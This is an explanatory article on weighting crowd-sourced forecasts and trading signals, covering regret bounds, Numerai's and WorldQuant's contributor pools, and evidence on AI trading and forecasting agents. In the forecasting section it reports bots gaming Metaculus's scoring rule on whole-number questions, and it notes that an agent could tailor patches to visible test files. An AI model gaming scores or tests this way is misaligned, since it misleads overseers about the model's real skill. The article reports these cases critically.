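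The loss is between 0 and 1, and η, at most 1/2, sets how fast the weights change. Suppose η is 0.1 and two equally weighted contributors forecast 80% and 40% for an event that happens. Their losses are 0.04 and 0.36, so their shares of the total weight become 50.8% and 49.2%.

The method's guarantee concerns regret, which is the aggregator's total loss minus that of the best single contributor in hindsight. The proof compares the total weight with the best contributor's weight:

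1. The total weight starts at n, the number of contributors. Each round multiplies it by 1 − η × (weighted average loss), so after T rounds it is at most n × exp(−ηL), where L is the sum of those average losses.
2. The total cannot be less than the best contributor's own weight, which is at least (1 − η) raised to the power of its total loss, L*.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L ≤ (1 + η)L* + ln(n)/η.
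4. Since L* is at most T, setting η = √(ln n / T) keeps the regret below 2√(T ln n).

The result holds however the outcomes arise, and the number of accounts matters little because only its logarithm enters the bound. For 1,000 contributors and 120 monthly forecasts, however, the bound allows an average loss 0.48 above the best contributor's. Always answering 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25, so the guarantee is useless at that sample size. After 100,000 forecasts, the allowed gap falls to 0.017. For squared error, a version that averages the forecasts has a much better bound, with a total gap of order ln n across all forecasts.

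### When contributors want weight

The guarantee compares the aggregator with the best of the submitted forecasts. If contributors misreport to gain weight, their submitted forecasts may be much worse than their actual beliefs.

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017), Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that under absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, no natural algorithm can keep average regret against the contributors' true beliefs close to zero in the long run. Under squared error, contributors who care about their raw weight have no reason to lie.

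Contributors, however, usually care about their share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that squared error then no longer makes honest reporting the best strategy. In their example, one contributor believes an event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose so much weight that a good score raises the first contributor's share more than it would if the event did not happen. With 100 contributors, its best report is about 66% when η is 0.5 and about 53% when η is 0.1, so slower updating reduces the distortion.

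Freeman and colleagues' remedy is to update shares directly, using each contributor's loss relative to the group:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)]

The shares still add up to one, and each contributor's new share decreases linearly with its own loss. A contributor therefore maximises its expected share by reporting honestly, and regret is still at most 2√(T ln n). However, this rule does not achieve the better bound for squared error.

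Their proof covers contributors who care only about the next round. Many will plan further ahead, especially if the prize comes at the end. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes an earlier result in which another weighting rule keeps regret of order √(T ln n) and gives contributors who plan ahead a reason to distort their reports by only an amount of order 1/√T. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (2025), Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi remove that incentive completely by choosing contributors through repeated lotteries, but their regret bound is of order √(Tn), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 contributors, that is about 12 times as large as √(T ln n). Few aggregators have enough outcomes to accept the larger regret, so slow updating with a slightly imperfect incentive is probably the better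 choice.

### Testing the blend

The aggregator may also have chosen a weighting rule that did well by luck. Before testing the rule live, the aggregator should write down how it will admit signals, set and update weights, and handle missing submissions. It should then compare the rule's live results with those of an equal-weight blend of the same signals, applying the same trading costs to both. If it changes the rule, it should start a new record and still count the old one as a trial.

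Comparing the two blends removes much of the luck they share. The standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about √[2(1 − ρ)/years], where ρ is the correlation between their returns. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error is 0.18 after three years, compared with 0.58 for either ratio alone. But at that correlation, a true Sharpe ratio advantage of 0.1 would take about 40 years to produce an expected t-statistic of 2.

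*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for forecasts in general. Two sets of weights on the same models must differ by a surprising amount before a test can tell them apart, because noise in the models is much larger than the effect of the weights.

Trying several rules on old data makes a false winner likely. If ten rules have no real advantage and their differences from the equal blend are independent, with the same correlation of 0.95, the best will appear to beat the blend by about 0.2 over five years. An aggregator should therefore keep equal weights as the default and use a more complicated rule only if it has a reason other than the backtest to expect a gain.

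## How Numerai and WorldQuant run contributor pools

Numerai and WorldQuant are hedge fund firms that collect trading signals from many outsiders. Numerai weights each signal by the money its contributor stakes on it, and pays only for how the signal performs after it is submitted. WorldQuant collects many small signals, screens them with backtests and limits on correlation, and attracts new contributors through a contest.

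Numerai's contributors stake the company's token, Numeraire (NMR). The white paper that introduced the token in 2017 presented staking as a way to discourage overfitting and multiple accounts. Numerai still uses staking, but it has repeatedly changed what it pays for, most recently in November 2026.

### One submission to Numerai

Numerai's *Staking* and Numerai's *Scoring* describe how a signal moves through the main tournament:

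1. The contributor downloads historical data and trains a model on it.
2. Numerai opens about five rounds a week. In each, the contributor submits a prediction for every stock before the deadline.
3. The contributor can stake 0.1 NMR or more on the submission. Unstaked submissions get the same scores, but no pay.
4. Numerai averages the submissions, weighted by stake, into a single signal called the Meta Model, which its fund uses for trading. Unstaked submissions have no weight.
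5. Numerai skips two trading days and scores the submission over the next 60. The final score arrives about 12 weeks after the round.
6. If the score is positive, the contributor gets the stake back with extra NMR. If it is negative, Numerai destroys some or all of the stake, so the company does not pocket the loss.

Until October 2026, Numerai hid stock names from contributors. Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026) gives real stock identifiers along with 1,040 features, so contributors can now add outside information such as news. But the identifiers make it easier for language models to recall past outcomes, so backtests on the 2019–2026 validation data are less trustworthy.

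The change also lets skilled contributors with enough capital trade on their own predictions instead of entering the tournament, because they can now match those predictions to real stocks. Numerai explained in its earlier documentation that nobody could trade on their own tournament predictions because the data was obfuscated. Stakes separate skilled contributors from imitators best when the skilled ones don't have this alternative.

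### How Numerai calculates the scores

Numerai pays for two scores. NCORR measures how well a signal predicts returns, and NMMC measures what it adds to the Meta Model. Both first remove exposures that many stocks share. If p is the list of predictions and N is a table of these exposures, with 300 columns according to Numerai's *Data*, the calculation is

neutral p = p − N × (N⁺ × p)

where N⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of N. This is the same as regressing the predictions on the exposures and keeping the residual. NCORR is the correlation of the neutral predictions with the target, a measure of each stock's later return.

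Numerai computes its standard correlation score, described in its *Definitions*, by converting the predictions' ranks to a normal distribution and raising both predictions and targets to the power of 1.5, keeping their signs. This gives more weight to the stocks a contributor ranks near the top or bottom.

Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains the second score. Numerai scales the predictions p and the Meta Model m to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, subtracts the part of p that m explains, and calculates the covariance of the rest with the target t:

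contribution = cov(p − ρm, t) = σ × (r − ρR)

Here ρ is the correlation between p and m, r and R are their respective correlations with the target, and σ is the target's standard deviation. An exact copy of the Meta Model has a contribution of zero. A signal that predicts returns can have a negative contribution if it is a worse version of what the Meta Model already contains.

For rounds opened since November 6, 2026, the return on a stake is

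round return = 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

with a maximum gain of 200% and a maximum loss of 100%. The weight of 32 looks much larger than 8, but the two scores have different scales. The 60-day targets in Numerai's definitions take five values between 0 and 1, and σ is only about 0.22. If the current target has the same scale, 32 × 0.22 is about 7, so the two parts get similar weight.

The table shows some possible returns if the Meta Model has a correlation of 0.03 with the target. All correlations are calculated after removing the shared exposures, and the calculation leaves out the extra weight on extreme predictions.

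| Signal | Correlation with target | Correlation with Meta Model | Return from NCORR | Return from NMMC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the Meta Model | 0.03 | 1.0 | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Weaker near-copy | 0.02 | 0.9 | 16% | −5% | 11% |
| Partly different | 0.02 | 0.4 | 16% | 6% | 22% |
| Unrelated | 0.02 | 0 | 16% | 14% | 30% |

The exact copy adds nothing but earns slightly more than the partly different signal, because NCORR rewards accuracy even when it is redundant. Contributors can take advantage of this without seeing the Meta Model, since anyone can submit the live predictions that Numerai publishes from its own benchmark models.

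### One payout under the current rules

Suppose a contributor with 64 NMR submits the partly different signal. Each round takes about 12 weeks to finish, so about 64 rounds overlap, and the contributor stakes 1 NMR on each. The contributor gets back 1.22 NMR from a round with the scores above and 0.78 NMR from a round with the opposite scores.

Numerai scheduled a further deduction, for rounds from November 14, based on churn, which measures how much a model's neutral predictions change from one submission to the next. The contributor keeps this fraction of any gain:

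fraction kept = min(1, 2 / (1 + exp[10 × (churn − 0.1)]))

At a churn of 0.2, the contributor keeps 54% of any gain, so the gain of 0.22 NMR falls to 0.12, while losses stay the same. If gains and losses were equally large before the deduction, this contributor would need to gain in 65% of rounds to break even. It makes sense to pay less for a signal that changes quickly, because it is expensive to trade.

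A model with no history has a churn of 1.0 and keeps only 0.02% of its gains. Newcomers therefore have reason to submit without a stake first, and contributors cannot profit by repeatedly switching to new accounts.

### What the stake deters

Pay is proportional to the stake, so a contributor who splits 64 NMR among 64 accounts with the same signal earns the same total as with one account. A contributor who uses many accounts to enter every possible sequence of predictions loses about as much on the bad accounts as they gain on the good ones. They can then advertise the account with the best record, but its past luck does not affect pay, because the payout on each stake depends only on a round that has not happened yet.

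Numerai does not let contributors erase a model's history, but it suggests that those who want a fresh record create a new model. Anyone choosing models by their records would therefore need to know how many models each contributor had started. Numerai avoids this problem by weighting models by stake instead of past scores.

The higher cap on gains slightly weakens the deterrent. With equal caps, an unskilled contributor whose scores are symmetric around zero expects to break even. With caps of +200% and −100%, the same contributor expects to gain about 0.4% of the stake per round if the standard deviation of the round return is 50%, and about 7% if it is 100%. The expected gain is small unless contributors can make their scores swing widely.

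Overfitting is harder to deter. Numerai acknowledges that random submissions sometimes score well by luck, and argues that a stake shows a submission is a sincere attempt to be accurate. But a stake, like an entry fee, does not stop someone who believes an overfitted backtest. That person loses money and their weight in the Meta Model falls over time, though the model includes the bad signal until then.

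### The staking system planned for July

The announcement *Numerai's NumerCon 2026* gave July 4 as the planned launch date for a new staking system. Numerai began moving its smaller cryptocurrency tournament to the system in June and its main tournament on August 28. Signals, another stock-prediction tournament, still uses the old system, according to its *Staking* rules. Numerai has not yet introduced the planned option to stake USDC, a token tied to the dollar.

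Under the old system, the same stake backed all the overlapping rounds. The main tournament had 24 overlapping rounds, and contributors could lose up to 5% of the stake in each, so the possible losses added up to 120%. Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* (2026) gives this leverage as the reason for the low limit per round. Under the new system, each token backs only one round, so Numerai can let contributors lose everything they staked on a round.

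The old system was also slow to release stakes. One user on Numerai's forum described working around this by dividing the money among nine model accounts and changing how many of them submitted each of three signals. This was a legitimate use of multiple accounts, but a check for duplicate submissions would have flagged it. Contributors can now change their stake on each model from one round to the next.

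The switch also came with much higher multipliers, but pay did not necessarily rise much. Numerai used to scale payouts down when the total stake exceeded 72,000 NMR. In its mid-2026 account of token buybacks, Numerai (2026) put the total stake at more than 1.1 million NMR. If nearly all of that was in the main tournament, the scaling factor was about 0.07. Steady scores of 0.02 for correlation and 0.002 for contribution would then have earned about 33% a year under the old rules and 37% under the rules introduced in August.

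### Why Numerai kept changing the score

Numerai once paid a bonus for a high place on the leaderboard. In its *MMC* announcement, the company said it was dropping the bonus mainly because a bad actor could game the system to guarantee high payouts. Numerai's *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* (2020) describes resistance to attack as a core goal of the contribution score that replaced the bonus.

| Date | Basis for pay in the main tournament |
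|---|---|
| May 2020 | Contribution becomes an option; the leaderboard bonus ends in September |
| Later, until the end of 2023 | "True contribution" (TC), which estimated a signal's effect on the fund's portfolio, alongside correlation |
| January 2024 | Contribution again, plus 0.5 × correlation |
| January 2026 | 0.75 × correlation + 2.25 × contribution |
| August 2026 | 3 × correlation + 15 × contribution, over 60 days instead of 20 |
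| November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC |

The January 2026 multipliers were up from 0.5 and 2.0, as Numerai (2026) reported at the time. They lasted less than eight months.

In late 2023 Numerai announced that it would pay only for contribution. In the forum thread *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, one contributor objected that people would retrain their models every round to chase whatever the Meta Model lacked. Another warned that without some reward for correlation, the Meta Model could swing back and forth. If it had too little momentum, for example, many contributors would add momentum at once, and then other signals would pay better. Long scoring delays make this more likely because contributors respond to scores that are weeks old.

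Numerai went ahead with staking on Meta Model Contribution (MMC) in January 2024, but it kept a smaller reward for correlation. In *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, a contributor argued that the correlation reward was still too low, because if the Meta Model predicted returns perfectly, every signal's contribution would be zero and nobody would be paid for having built the model. Another asked whether past payouts had already covered that work. Leave-one-out scoring can also give no credit to the contributors who together built a successful model.

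Another objection in the 2023 thread was that the bets were too large. If a contributor is right 52% of the time and each round wins or loses 10% of a compounding stake, the stake will shrink in the long run despite the contributor's edge. At 5% it will grow. The new system allows smaller bets by letting contributors choose how much to stake on each round. But neighbouring rounds share nearly all of their 60 scoring days, so many of the 64 stakes can lose together. The roughly 260 rounds in a year span only about four separate 60-day periods.

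### Large stakes and slow learning

Numerai's payouts increase the weight of contributors who do well, and burned stakes reduce the weight of the rest, much as in the multiplicative weights method. Unlike in that method, contributors choose their starting weights and can add money at any time.

One contributor to the 2023 thread calculated that the 50 largest stakes made up 63% of the Meta Model. The 33 that had scored below average over the past year made up 49%, and the other 17 made up 15%. The contributor wanted higher multipliers so that the weights would adjust faster.

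If the better group's stakes grew by 20% a year, the other group's shrank by 10%, and nobody added or withdrew money, the better group would need about four years to catch up. But a single year of scores is noisy, so some of the 33 were probably skilled but unlucky, and a faster adjustment would have penalized them too. A below-average signal can still improve a blend.

In an older thread, *The Un-Meta Model*, the author made the opposite complaint, that pay was too low to attract good data scientists. The author doubted that fear of multiple accounts justified the design and proposed prizes for the top model at each stake level. Such prizes would reward anyone who entered many different signals at the lowest level, much as the leaderboard bonus did.

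### AI agents in the tournament

In 2026 Numerai began to design the tournament for AI agents. Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026) introduced Numerai Skills, a set of open-source research instructions that agents can follow for hours without help. It also promoted a direct interface that lets agents create models, upload predictions and retrieve scores. The interface is based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to use outside tools. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports more than 100,000 sessions since the interface launched, though one agent can account for many sessions.

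By default, an agent's access key allows uploads but not staking, according to Numerai's *API Keys*. The agent can therefore search freely without risking money, unless its owner permits staking.

The published instructions encourage long searches. Numerai tells agents to test four or five configurations at a time and continue until the main score stops improving. The number of trials therefore depends on the results, and only a trial ledger would record it. Numerai also usefully warns agents to suspect leakage if an early test shows an average correlation above 0.04.

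NumeraiAgentBench, an outside project, tests coding agents by giving them an objective and access to the tournament, then letting them work alone (*How It Works*). Its *Activity Feed* (2026) follows one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Code, that trained thousands of models and kept those that improved its blend on the validation data. By May 8 the blend contained 2,449 models and had a validation correlation of 0.100.

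That figure is probably inflated. The feed implies that a typical single model had a correlation of about 0.02. An equal blend of 2,449 such models would reach 0.10 only if their average correlation with one another were as low as about 0.04, which is unlikely for models trained on the same data. The agent also optimised the blend's weights and used the same validation score to judge each addition, so the score had become part of the training.

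The benchmark's scores provide little evidence about forecasting skill so far. Speed, reliability, code quality and breadth of research make up 40% of the final score. NumeraiAgentBench's *Claude Code (Level 4)* page shows that in March the same agent had a provisional score of 0.92 out of 1 for these, while its final score was still pending. *A Curated Home for Community Initiatives*, by Numerai's elected contributor council, the Council of Elders, links to a leaderboard that compares agents by payouts, contribution and submission rates. Payouts are the more useful measure, since an agent cannot raise them by searching old data.

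Agents could also make the pool less diverse, because many will start from the same instructions and language models. Similar submissions would earn little from NMMC, but they would still earn NCORR payouts for the signal they share.

### What the fund's results can establish

Numerai managed more than $900 million in December 2026, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek. Assets grow through investor deposits as well as profits, so this increase of about 67% is not the fund's return.

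Few figures for the fund's returns are public. Numerai (2025) said JPMorgan had secured "capacity" of $500 million after a "breakthrough year". Capacity is room to invest that much, and the money may not be in the fund yet. A poster in the 2023 thread took it for granted that the fund was doing worse than its scores suggested. One good year is weak evidence of skill without the results of the other years.

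Even a complete record of returns could not show how much the contributors had added. Numerai's staff remove common risks from the Meta Model, build the portfolio and decide how much to trade. Hedgeweek reports that the firm also uses AI to improve its risk models and portfolio construction. Any of this work might improve returns, and there is no otherwise identical fund without contributors to compare against.

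The most relevant evidence is Numerai's statement that its Meta Model continues to outperform its internal models. Numerai gives no figures, and a blend of thousands of signals should have an advantage over any single model. A fairer test would compare the Meta Model with a blend of the internal models, using the same risk controls and trading costs for both. If the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.8 and the Meta Model's portfolio had a true Sharpe ratio 0.3 higher, the expected t-statistic for the difference would reach 2 after about 18 years.

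Numerai's contributors do not have to add much to returns to be worth their cost. Numerai paid them about $254,000 in December 2025, when it managed about $560 million. At that rate, payouts equal about 0.5% of assets a year.

### WorldQuant's tests and contest

WorldQuant relies more on screening signals before it uses them. Contributors submit formulas that predict price movements, and each formula must pass backtests and differ enough from existing signals. A formula can be weak on its own because the firm combines many of them.

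Backtest thresholds become less informative as it gets easier to test many formulas. Suppose a firm accepts any formula with a Sharpe ratio above 1.25 over five years. An unskilled formula has about a 0.26% chance of passing, so if contributors test 15 million independent formulas, about 40,000 unskilled ones will pass. The firm can raise the threshold to account for the number of trials, but only for trials that contributors run in its own simulator.

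If a firm rejects any signal whose correlation with an existing one is above 0.7, it keeps out near-copies, but a contributor can still submit many signals just below the limit. If every pair had a correlation of 0.7, an equal blend of any number of them would diversify no better than about 1.4 independent signals. Numerai's contribution score handles this better because it compares each signal with the whole blend and reduces pay gradually instead of at a cutoff.

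Registration for WorldQuant's annual contest, the International Quant Championship, nearly doubled from roughly 80,000 people in 2025 to about 156,000 in 2026, according to KSL's *AI use lifts participation in WorldQuant contest*. The firm credits wider use of AI, which has helped more students build trading models. Many people who register may never submit a signal.

The best backtest result that luck alone can produce depends less on the number of entrants than on the number of formulas each one tries. If every entrant submitted one formula with no predictive power, and the five-year backtests were independent, the best Sharpe ratio would rise only from about 1.9 with 80,000 entrants to 2.0 with 156,000. If AI tools let each of the 156,000 try 100 such formulas and submit the best, the top ratio would rise to about 2.4.

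## Applying the tests to AI agents inside and outside markets

AI agents now enter Numerai's tournament and help people write formulas for WorldQuant, but extra submissions help an aggregator only if some of them predict well. Live evidence on trading agents is mostly discouraging. Forecasting bots have done much better, and outputs such as code are often easier to check than trades.

### Two fleets of trading agents

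The largest live record comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs trading platforms for AI agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its fleets. In the first, agents running on Qwen3-235B traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies over 21 days in February and March 2026, using real cryptocurrency that users had put into 3,505 accounts. In the second, from June to August, users created more than 500 agents, about 100 of which were active at a time. These agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Nearly all the active agents ran on Qwen3.7-plus.

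Both fleets did badly. Only 16% of the accounts in the first fleet made a profit after paying a 2.3% fee on every trade. The second fleet lost $217,000 in seven weeks and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of its trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange.

The comparison with retail traders is weaker than it looks. Barton and colleagues found that the outcomes of trades made on the same day are so correlated that ordinary confidence intervals are about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the nine-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the retail traders did, so a falling market would have hurt them more.

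An aggregator would mainly want to know whether some agents were reliably better than others. Two tests of whether successful agents stayed successful found correlations of 0.02 and 0.07, neither significant. If these were ordinary correlation tests, their p-values imply about 25 observations in the first and 500 in the second. The tests therefore don't rule out a true correlation of up to about 0.16, the upper limit at Quantopian.

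The laboratory also measured luck by running identical agents. Agents with identical prompts had results about $3,500 apart. In one pair of otherwise identical agents with schedules 15 minutes apart, one gained $21 and the other lost $88. An aggregator can run the same check by entering several clones of one agent in its own pool. If the clones' scores are spread as widely as the other agents' scores, the ranking is mostly luck.

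The agents' bet sizes made their losses worse. They typically borrowed enough to multiply their gains and losses by five, however volatile the market was. About 3% of positions were liquidated, meaning they were forcibly closed after losses used up most of the money backing them. These positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. Most of the trading was simulated, and the laboratory's simulator liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have. An aggregator that collects only rankings and sets the bet sizes itself would avoid much of this damage, but it would still need agents that can predict prices.

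A stronger model might not have helped. The laboratory replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models and found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions. But the situations came from only seven days, too few to rule out a useful difference.

### Longer tests and missing trial counts

Published backtests of trading agents usually look much better. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested two well-known agents, FinMem and FinAgent, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla over six months. For the same stock and period, the retest gave 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini.

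Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004–2024, included companies that had left the market, and chose the stocks by fixed rules. The table shows average Sharpe ratios for two of those rules. ARIMA is a simple statistical forecast based on past prices.

| Stocks | Buy and hold | ARIMA | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Strong recent returns | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

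Buying and holding did significantly better than either agent, even though GPT-4o's training data probably covered much of the period. ARIMA's lead in the second row is less convincing because it was one of 15 methods compared.

The study is less conclusive about whether the agents had skill beyond their exposure to the market. FinAgent's estimated alpha on the stocks with strong recent returns was 6.6% a year. The estimate's p-value of 0.35 implies a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a valuable skill.

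Zhang's audit of papers on language-model trading shows why their results are hard to judge. Zhang fixed the questions, the analysis and five predictions before examining any paper, and the audit also covered the papers' controls for model memory. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 38 deducted no trading costs, and only seven estimated costs from market data. The median test lasted 12 months. Over that period, the best of 25 unskilled strategies would have a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 on average. The median was also 2.0 among the 13 papers that stated a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion.

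Twenty-three papers reported a number of trials, but 13 of them counted only repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds. Those runs show how much the results vary, not how many candidates the developers searched. Seven more papers corrected their results for multiple testing. Language models coded the papers for the audit, and Zhang sells research tools in this field, but anyone can check the published codes against the supporting quotes.

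Newer models have produced more encouraging results. For *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) gave four models seven brokers' research reports and had them develop stock-ranking signals over several rounds, using Chinese market data from 2022 and 2023. For each report, a fixed rule then selected a group of signals from all those a model had produced. The researchers removed returns from common investment styles and scored the groups from 0 to 100 on data from 2024 and 2025.

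| Model | Average score on 2024–2025 data |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26.2 |

All four models' signals had looked about equally good on the earlier data, so an aggregator could not have ranked the models by their backtests. The signals picked by the fixed rule averaged 48.4, compared with 35.9 for those the models picked themselves. This suggests that an aggregator should ask an agent for all its candidate signals and choose among them itself.

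Part of the fixed rule's advantage may come from spreading risk over more signals. Each model also researched each report only once, and models released in 2026 may have learned about the 2024–2025 market in training.

### Forecasting bots against people

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence than trading because many bots answer the same questions and each question has a clear outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran one from January to April 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Its *FutureEval spring results* compare a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 of the questions.

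Metaculus chose the team by ranking the bots on the other questions and taking the top ten, so luck in qualifying could not inflate the team's score against the professionals. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score for each yes-or-no question was 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. Over all 99 questions, the bots averaged −1.25, which is roughly what they would score by giving the actual outcome 79% when the professionals gave it 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so it is unclear which group forecast better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03.

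Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, better than the best single bot's −4.51. Larger teams did worse, probably because taking the median gave weak bots as much influence as strong ones. The scores were too noisy to show which size from two to ten was best.

Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers and tested whether each of 33 bot features was related to performance. Four had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Metaculus did not make a similar correction to the leaderboard, but it warned that luck could affect individual rankings and that the scores did not clearly separate the top ten bots.

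Some bots exploited the scoring rule on questions whose answers must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. The form accepted any probability curve, and these bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more useful. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

Bot makers can also overfit their prompts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, describes a GPT-4.1 prompt that had come closer than the standard prompt to the Metaculus community's forecasts in testing. But on about 350 live questions, it averaged only 2.76 points, compared with 4.71 for the standard prompt.

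### Forecasting bots against the market price

ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, with no stated correction for multiple testing, though a correction would only have made the differences less significant. The larger problem is that failing to find a difference does not establish that two forecasters are equally good. The superforecasters' predictions also date from 2024, so the comparison relies on adjusting for differences between the questions each group answered.

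Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the market's estimate from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether each of 527 entries beat the market on these questions, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%. None did significantly better, and 442 did significantly worse. The test used the market price on the due date, which was slightly more accurate than the one forecasters had seen.

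The uncorrected p-values were 0.004 for Cassi AI's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers it fair to leave both uncorrected because other people had already named Cassi and the superforecasters. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. But the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi because it ranked so high, probably on many of the same questions, so Cassi's p-value still needs a correction.

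Submitting the market price shown would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50. Three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored 70.9 or lower. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it. An aggregator that pays only for accuracy would pay mostly for the market price, which it already has.

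### Outputs without returns

AI agents also write code, propose research hypotheses and label data. None of these outputs has a Sharpe ratio, but choosing the best of many attempts inflates their scores too.

| In trading | Code patches | Research hypotheses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial ledger | Every patch written and every test run | Every hypothesis and every way of analysing the data | Every prompt and model version scored on known answers |
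| Threshold | Best test score expected from N ordinary patches | Significance cutoff corrected for all the hypotheses | Best accuracy expected from N equally good labellers |
| Live record | Fresh tests, then bugs and reversals after release | Experiments whose results come after the forecast | Blind expert checks of new items |

If 1,000 labellers are each right 80% of the time and the aggregator checks 100 labels from each, the highest score will be about 92% on average. Similarly, an agent that tests 200 false hypotheses at the 5% level will find about ten significant results. As in Gencay's system for trading strategies, the ledger should record every test automatically.

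A live record for research hypotheses can take years to build. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* will ask entrants to forecast the results of social science experiments from the researchers' published plans. It is scheduled to open in December 2026, with forecasts due in March 2027 and winners announced in January 2028. The organisers will exclude any study whose results become known before the deadline, and study authors must declare their involvement. However, if only the top entrants win prizes, entrants may have reason to exaggerate their forecasts even under a proper scoring rule.

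### Choosing the best of 100 patches

Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a patch that lets a program read old data files. Every version works on 70% of users' files, but different versions fail on different files. The aggregator tests each version on 50 randomly chosen files and picks the one with the highest score.

The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 100 versions will pass on about 85% of the test files, though it will work on only 70% of users' files. A single version has a 0.7% chance of passing on at least 43 of the 50 test files, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 52%.

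Now suppose one version works on 90% of users' files. It has about a 78% chance of scoring highest outright, so the test suite helps find it. To confirm the choice, the aggregator can run the top five versions on 200 new files. An ordinary version will score about 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the better one should be easy to identify.

This second test might take an hour, while a trading signal would need years of new returns to provide equally clear evidence. The new files must stay hidden from the agent, which could otherwise write code that handles only those files. The tests also have to resemble real use. If none of them includes a damaged file, adding more tests of the same kind will not reveal that the patch crashes on damaged files.

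### Proofs that a computer can check

Selection matters much less when the check makes no mistakes. If 3,600 flawed proofs go to a reviewer who accepts 1% of them, about 36 get through. A sound proof checker would accept none, so a proof that passes is valid even if a million attempts failed before it.

The aggregator still has to fix the statement in advance, because an agent that can rewrite both the statement and the proof could keep weakening the statement until it becomes provable.

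Estimating an agent's success rate also requires the number of attempts. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The share it fully solved is lower because the 372 include partial results.

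The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. The roughly 3,600 unsuccessful problems don't affect whether those proofs are correct. But they matter to someone deciding how much to spend on having the model attempt another 100 similar problems, who should expect progress on about nine.

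### When a model update breaks the record

An AI agent's track record reflects the model, prompt, tools and settings that produced it. If the developer changes any of these, past results may no longer predict future ones. In the spring tournament, Metaculus let outside developers update their bots at any time, so a bot's score may combine results from several versions. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged for the whole season.

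A bot's settings can matter as much as its model. Among Metaculus's own bots, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with standard effort. The newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 with high effort. The gap between the two high-effort bots could be luck, but an aggregator should not assume that every update is an improvement.

Refusing all updates would not keep the record stable either, because a model's knowledge goes out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years.

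An aggregator can keep an updated agent's old record but treat it as less certain. Suppose it estimates the agent's true Sharpe ratio at 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and past updates to agents in the pool changed their true ratios by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3. If those changes averaged zero, the estimate for the new version is still 0.6, but its standard deviation rises to √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5. The shrinkage formula then gives a year of new results a weight of 20% instead of 14%.

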